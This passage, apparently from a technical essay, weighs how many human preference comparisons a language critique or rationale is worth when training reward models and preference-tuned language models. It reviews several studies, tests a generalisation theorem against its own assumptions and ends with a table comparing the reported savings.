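| Command R | 66.9% | about 62,000 |
| Llama 2 70B | 66.9% | about 62,000 |
| Command R+ | 69.0% | about 90,000 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 74.7% | more than 200,000 |

Dividing 200,000 by 5,000 gives the figure of 40, which is the value of a pair with its two critiques. Without them, the pair's label would still have been worth one plain pair. A single critique by GPT-4 Turbo therefore saved at least (200,000 − 5,000) / 10,000 = 19.5 comparisons.

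The ratios look large partly because accuracy rises slowly as plain pairs are added. Command R+'s critiques gave only 2 points more accuracy than Command R's, but matching those 2 points took another 28,000 plain pairs. The figures of 62,000 and 90,000 are estimates, interpolated linearly between measurements at 50,000 and 100,000 pairs.

They also depend on the mix of questions. Nearly half of RewardBench tests reasoning, where GPT-4 Turbo's critiques raised accuracy from 72% to 85%. On ordinary chat, the plain model trained on 5,000 pairs was right only 25% of the time, much worse than guessing. GPT-4 Turbo's critiques raised this to 38%, while training on more pairs raised it to about 91%.

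### Who pays for the critiques

People wrote none of the critiques in these results, so the saving is in human labels and the cost is in computing. That cost continues after training because the reward model needs a critique of every answer it scores:

| | Plain pairs | GPT-4 Turbo's critiques |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human labels | more than 200,000 | 5,000 |
| Critiques for training | 0 | 10,000 |
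| Critiques for testing on RewardBench | 0 | 5,970 |
| Critiques for scoring a million new answers | 0 | 1,000,000 |

It might still be practical for people to write the critiques in the training set. A GPT-4 Turbo critique printed by Ye and colleagues has 124 words. At that length, someone typing 40 words a minute would need about 500 hours to type all 10,000, while labelling another 195,000 pairs at a minute each would take 3,250 hours. But critiques of a million new answers would take more than 50,000 hours to type, so human critiques are practical in this design only if a model learns to imitate them.

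Ye and colleagues tried a small number of human critiques early on. They report slightly higher accuracy than with GPT-4 Turbo's critiques but give no figures, so there is no equivalent of the ratio of 40 for human critiques.

Bad critiques can make the reward model worse. A reward model trained from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 was 53.2% accurate without critiques, 65.1% with critiques from GPT-4 Turbo, and 44.6% with critiques from the small Llama 2 chat model.

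Critiques also helped less when the reward model had already learned from many comparisons. With 200,000 training pairs, Command R+'s critiques made little difference to overall accuracy. Another test started from Command R, a version of the 35-billion-parameter model already trained on a large amount of preference data. It scored 77.8% without critiques, 77.2% with GPT-4 Turbo's and 66.2% with Command R+'s. GPT-4 Turbo's critiques still raised accuracy on trick questions from 74% to 82%, but lowered it on most of the rest.

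Some of the benefit presumably comes from what the critic already knows. Ye and colleagues argue that this knowledge doesn't explain all of it, because Command R+ did badly when they asked it to score the answers itself. On reasoning questions, it gave the better answer a higher score only 7% of the time. However, many of its failures were ties, which counted as errors, so the 7% reflects the coarse 0-to-10 scale more than what Command R+ knew. When it wrote a critique before scoring, it produced fewer ties and reached 37%.

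### Adding a reason to the training loss

Paying for language only during training avoids the continuing cost. Just and colleagues do this with direct preference optimisation. They start from the identity

P(preference, rationale) = P(preference) × P(rationale, given the preference),

with each term also conditional on the prompt and the two answers. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the loss becomes

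loss = preference loss − γ · ln P(rationale | prompt, answers, preference).

The second term trains the model to write the reason for a choice it is given. The constant γ sets this term's weight and was 2 in the main experiments. After training, the model answers new prompts without writing reasons.

The researchers used up to 12,000 pairs from the Orca dataset. In the main experiments, Mistral-7B-Instruct generated the reasons and was also the model they trained. They measured how often GPT-4o chose the trained model's answers over those of a version that had only learned to imitate the dataset's preferred answers. With reasons, the win rate reached 60% with 3,000 pairs and later rose above 66%, while without them it levelled off at about 60% with 9,000 pairs.

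That makes each explained pair worth three plain ones, but another comparison from the same experiments gives a much higher number. A model trained on 1,000 explained pairs beat one trained on 11,000 plain pairs when GPT-4o compared their answers directly, which implies a ratio of more than 11. Plain training never reached 66%, so the ratio is undefined at that level of performance. Once the plain model has stopped improving, choosing a higher target can make N/n arbitrarily large.

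The judge may have favoured the models trained with reasons. It was asked which answer was "more helpful, harmless, and concise", and many of the generated reasons included praise for conciseness. On Orca, training with reasons cut the average answer length from 2,021 to 364. Such a bias can't be the whole explanation, because reasons also improved the results on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark with a length-adjusted score.

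General reasons worked better than detailed ones. A general reason might be that one answer is direct while the other includes unnecessary information, and a detailed one might go through the calculation in each answer. Models trained on general reasons reached a high win rate with fewer pairs. For one of the other models, Zephyr-7B, detailed reasons brought no improvement over plain training. Just and colleagues suggest that general reasons repeat the same qualities, so the model can apply them to other prompts. If that is right, general reasons are more useful for a small dataset even though they contain less information about each pair.

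The abstract of a later version of the paper, *Data-Centric Human Preference with Rationales for Direct Preference Alignment*, still reports faster learning and better final models, but no longer mentions less wordiness or fewer hallucinations, which the original abstract listed as benefits. The evidence on hallucinations was thin, with gains of 0.8 and 1.6 points on a set of trivia questions.

### A guarantee for very short reasons

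The original version also contains a mathematical argument that reasons reduce the amount of data needed. Let Z be the label, which says which of two answers is better, S the prompt and both answers, and R the rationale. A model with parameters θ learns to predict Z from S and R, and another with parameters θ′ learns to predict it from S alone. The theorem limits the generalisation gap, which is the difference between a model's average loss on its n training examples and on new ones:

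gap with rationales ≤ √((2σ²/n) · (I(θ; Z) + δ + η₁))

gap without rationales ≤ √((2σ²/n) · (I(θ′; Z) + I(θ′; S | Z))).

Here I is mutual information and σ measures how widely the loss can vary. The constants δ and η₁ come from two assumptions:

- H(R | Z) ≤ η₁, so someone who knows the label has little uncertainty left about the rationale.
- I(θ; S | Z, R) ≤ δ, so the trained model captures little about the prompt and answers that the label and rationale don't already contain.

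Another assumption is that the rationale nearly reveals the label. If I(θ; Z) and I(θ′; Z) are about equal, the limit is lower with rationales whenever δ + η₁ is smaller than I(θ′; S | Z).

The assumption about η₁ rules out most reasons that people would write. The entropy of the rationale is

H(R) = I(R; Z) + H(R | Z) ≤ 1 + η₁ bits,

because a label with two possible values can share at most one bit with anything. If η₁ is 0.1, the rationale has at most 1.1 bits of entropy, enough to choose between about two equally likely texts. "The first answer is better" and "the second answer is better" would use up nearly all of it.

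One of the general reasons in the paper takes 46 words to explain that an answer correctly names the kidneys while the other goes into too much detail. Even if each word adds only half a bit on average, reasons like this have 23 bits of entropy, and η₁ must be at least 22. A small η₁ also means that the rationale adds almost nothing to the label, since

I(R; S | Z) ≤ H(R | Z) ≤ η₁.

The rationale can carry at most η₁ bits about the particular prompt and answers beyond what the label carries. A comment such as "the roommate left in March, not May" is useful because it depends on the particular answers.

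The formula divides η₁ by n, but the proof applies η₁ to the whole training set, so η₁ has to cover the entropy of all n rationales together. If the examples are independent and each rationale has h units of entropy given its label, η₁ must be at least n·h. The n then cancels, and the theorem's limit on the gap between the two losses is at least √(2σ²h), however much data there is. For a loss between 0 and 1, σ can be ½. With 22 bits per rationale, or about 15 in the formula's natural-logarithm units, the limit is at least 2.7. The gap can't exceed 1 anyway, so the theorem guarantees nothing for rationales like these.

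The theorem also concerns a different kind of model from the one tested. The theorem's model reads the rationale before predicting the label, which is easy if the rationale nearly reveals the label. The model in the experiments learns to write rationales, then has to answer new prompts without them. Even if both upper bounds applied, a smaller upper bound wouldn't prove that the actual gap is smaller.

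Just and colleagues also trained a model on shuffled reasons, and it almost never beat one trained on the original reasons. They see this as support for the theorem, interpreting irrelevant reasons as a case of large η₁. But shuffling keeps the same collection of reasons and only breaks their links to the labels and answers, so it can raise H(R | Z) by at most one bit per reason. That is small compared with the initial value of at least 22 bits. A more natural explanation is that the shuffled reasons no longer described the answers next to them, which η₁ doesn't measure.

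An analysis in the appendix avoids the entropy problem by reducing each rationale to a single bit, the answer it supports. That bit can help someone guess a missing label, but in a dataset that already has the labels, it can at best repeat them.

### How feedback can shorten a search

Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025) develop a more general theory in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*. An agent tries an action, receives a comment and tries again, without ever seeing its reward. It considers a set of hypotheses about what the task rewards and discards those that conflict with the comments.

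The main quantity in the theory is the transfer eluder dimension. After the agent has received comments on several actions, another action is still informative if two hypotheses fit all those comments about equally well but predict clearly different rewards for it. The dimension is the length of the longest possible sequence of actions in which each one is still informative after comments on the earlier ones. A small dimension means that the agent can learn the rewards from a few comments.

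The researchers illustrate this with a mathematical solution that has L steps, each with K possible versions, of which one is right. The reward is 1 if every step is right and 0 otherwise. The last column gives the numbers for five steps with ten versions each, leaving out constant factors:

| Feedback on each attempt | Dimension grows like | With L = 5 and K = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whether the whole solution is right | K^L | 100,000 |
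| Which step is the first wrong one | K · L | 50 |
| How to correct the first wrong step | L | 5 |
| The full solution | 1 | 1 |

With only "right" or "wrong" as feedback, the agent may have to try every combination. If it learns where the first error is, it can keep the earlier steps and try at most ten versions of the faulty one. A correction removes the need for that search too.

Language can be exponentially better than rewards in this sense, but the reward here is very uninformative. Nearly every attempt is wrong, and learning that one is wrong rules out only one solution in 100,000. Comparisons could do much better if a person could tell which of two solutions has more correct steps. The agent could then hold a knockout contest among the ten versions of each step while keeping the other steps fixed. Finding the best of ten takes nine comparisons, so all five steps would take 45, about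 the same as being told where the first error is. Corrections would still be better, but by a factor of nine instead of 20,000. *Critique-GRPO* (2025) uses the same theory to argue that critiques bring an exponential saving in reasoning tasks. It too compares critiques with learning from rewards alone, so the result is little help in working out how many human comparisons a critique is worth.

Xu and colleagues also prove that their algorithm, HELiX, learns from comments. Its total shortfall in reward over T attempts grows no faster than about

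T^(3/4) · √(transfer eluder dimension),

apart from factors that depend on the set of hypotheses. The average shortfall per attempt therefore shrinks towards zero. Because of the square root, cutting the dimension from 100,000 to 50 lowers this limit by a factor of about 45, not 2,000.

Another result is that comments are never harder to learn from than rewards, provided they distinguish any two hypotheses that predict different rewards. The agent must also be able to check whether a hypothesis fits a comment, and on average the true hypothesis must fit the comments at least as well as any other. The theory allows small errors here, but it doesn't cover people who consistently give accuracy as their reason when they want something else, because a false hypothesis would then fit their comments better than the true one.

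The experiments don't test the predicted advantage over rewards. In the games Battleship and Minesweeper, HELiX scored higher than a language model that simply reasoned about the next move, but both received the same feedback. The theory concerns an agent that can keep trying until it finds a good action. A reward model has to judge answers to prompts that nobody has commented on, and being able to find one solution efficiently doesn't guarantee being able to judge those answers.

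### Reasons from people

Explained pairs save human time only if N/n is larger than the time an explained pair takes divided by the time a plain pair takes. Just and colleagues' experiment gave a ratio of three, so explaining a choice must take less than twice as long as making it. Hancock and colleagues' annotators took twice as long on an explained example as on a plain one, which would be within this limit.

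In *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026), 32 trained annotators compared chatbot answers, then explained their choices aloud while watching a replay of their own screens. Collecting the explanations took roughly five times as long per pair as collecting the choices. If an explained pair takes six times as long as a plain one and replaces three plain pairs, getting the same result with explanations takes twice as much time. Even if it replaced 40 plain pairs, using explanations would be less than seven times as fast.

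He and colleagues used the explanations to predict each annotator's later choices. They showed a language model between one and eight of the annotator's earlier judgements and asked whether that person would prefer answer A, prefer answer B or have no preference. Adding the spoken reasons to these examples raised accuracy from 48.9% to 50.5% for harmlessness judgements, and from 50.1% to 53.7% for helpfulness judgements.

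Judging more examples was often a better use of annotators' time than giving reasons. Going from one example to four raised average accuracy by 5.6 points for harmlessness and 2.8 for helpfulness. Those three extra judgements take less time than giving a reason for one. Going from four to eight added almost nothing, so reasons might be worth more after four examples. This comparison is rough because the averages for each number of examples include conditions with and without reasons. Averaged over all conditions, the method was also not significantly better than always predicting the annotator's most common answer.

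Human reasons can also make a poor training target. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) found that models learned to choose between two answers better from the label alone than from people's written justifications. It suggests that a model can work out why an answer is better more effectively by itself than by following people's explanations. Copying a justification word for word may simply be a bad way to use it, since Wang and colleagues got better verdicts by rewarding critiques that made the same points as human ones.

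The most direct evidence on experts' time comes from *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), in which practising lawyers evaluated documents that a language model had written at three levels of quality for 30 legal tasks. The lawyers compared some documents in pairs and scored others against a rubric that legal experts had written for each task. The researchers could then check which method recovered the intended order of quality.

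Comparisons took less than half as long as rubrics and were more accurate. The average rank correlation with the intended order was 0.91 for comparisons and 0.15 for rubrics. Individual judgements also favoured the better document more often with comparisons, 67% of the time against 54%. The three quality levels came from different prompts, and the rubrics may not have covered what the prompts changed. Scoring a fixed list also differs from giving one's own reason for a choice. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that more detailed expert feedback is more informative.

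### The savings side by side

The table puts these results next to the earlier ones:

| Study | Who supplied the language | Compared with | Result | Cost or help outside the main count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hancock and colleagues | Mostly annotators | Plain labels for classifiers | 5 to 100 times fewer examples | Each explanation took as long as two labels |
| Yang, Jun and colleagues | Ten robot users | The same number of comparisons | Better ratings in 11.3% less time | 321 trajectories and 496 sentences beforehand |
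| Hwang and colleagues | The researchers, from the true reward | Plain comparisons | 200 explained pairs beat 2,000 plain ones | Reasons that were always correct, and a second task with the colours reversed |
| Ye and colleagues | Language models | Plain comparisons | 12 to more than 40 times fewer labels | A new critique for every answer |
| Just and colleagues | A language model | Plain comparisons | About three times fewer pairs | Generating the reasons and training on them |
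| *HelpSteer2-Preference* | Annotators | The label alone | Worse with justifications | Time to write them |
| He and colleagues | Annotators, speaking aloud | The same examples without reasons | 1.6 and 3.6 points more accurate | About five times the annotation time |
| Yang, Chen and colleagues | Legal experts, through rubrics | Comparisons by lawyers | Less accurate with rubrics | More than twice the annotation time, plus writing the rubrics |

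Among the reward-learning studies, all savings of threefold or more come from language that annotators didn't have to write. Those ratios measure how far a language model's knowledge, or a researcher's knowledge of the true reward, can replace human labels, but not how many comparisons a person should give up to explain one.

To find out, researchers could give two groups of annotators the same number of hours, have only one group explain its choices, and train a reward model on each group's work. There seems to be no published test of this kind for reward models that judge text. The robot study comes closest, but its users gave comments instead of comparisons.
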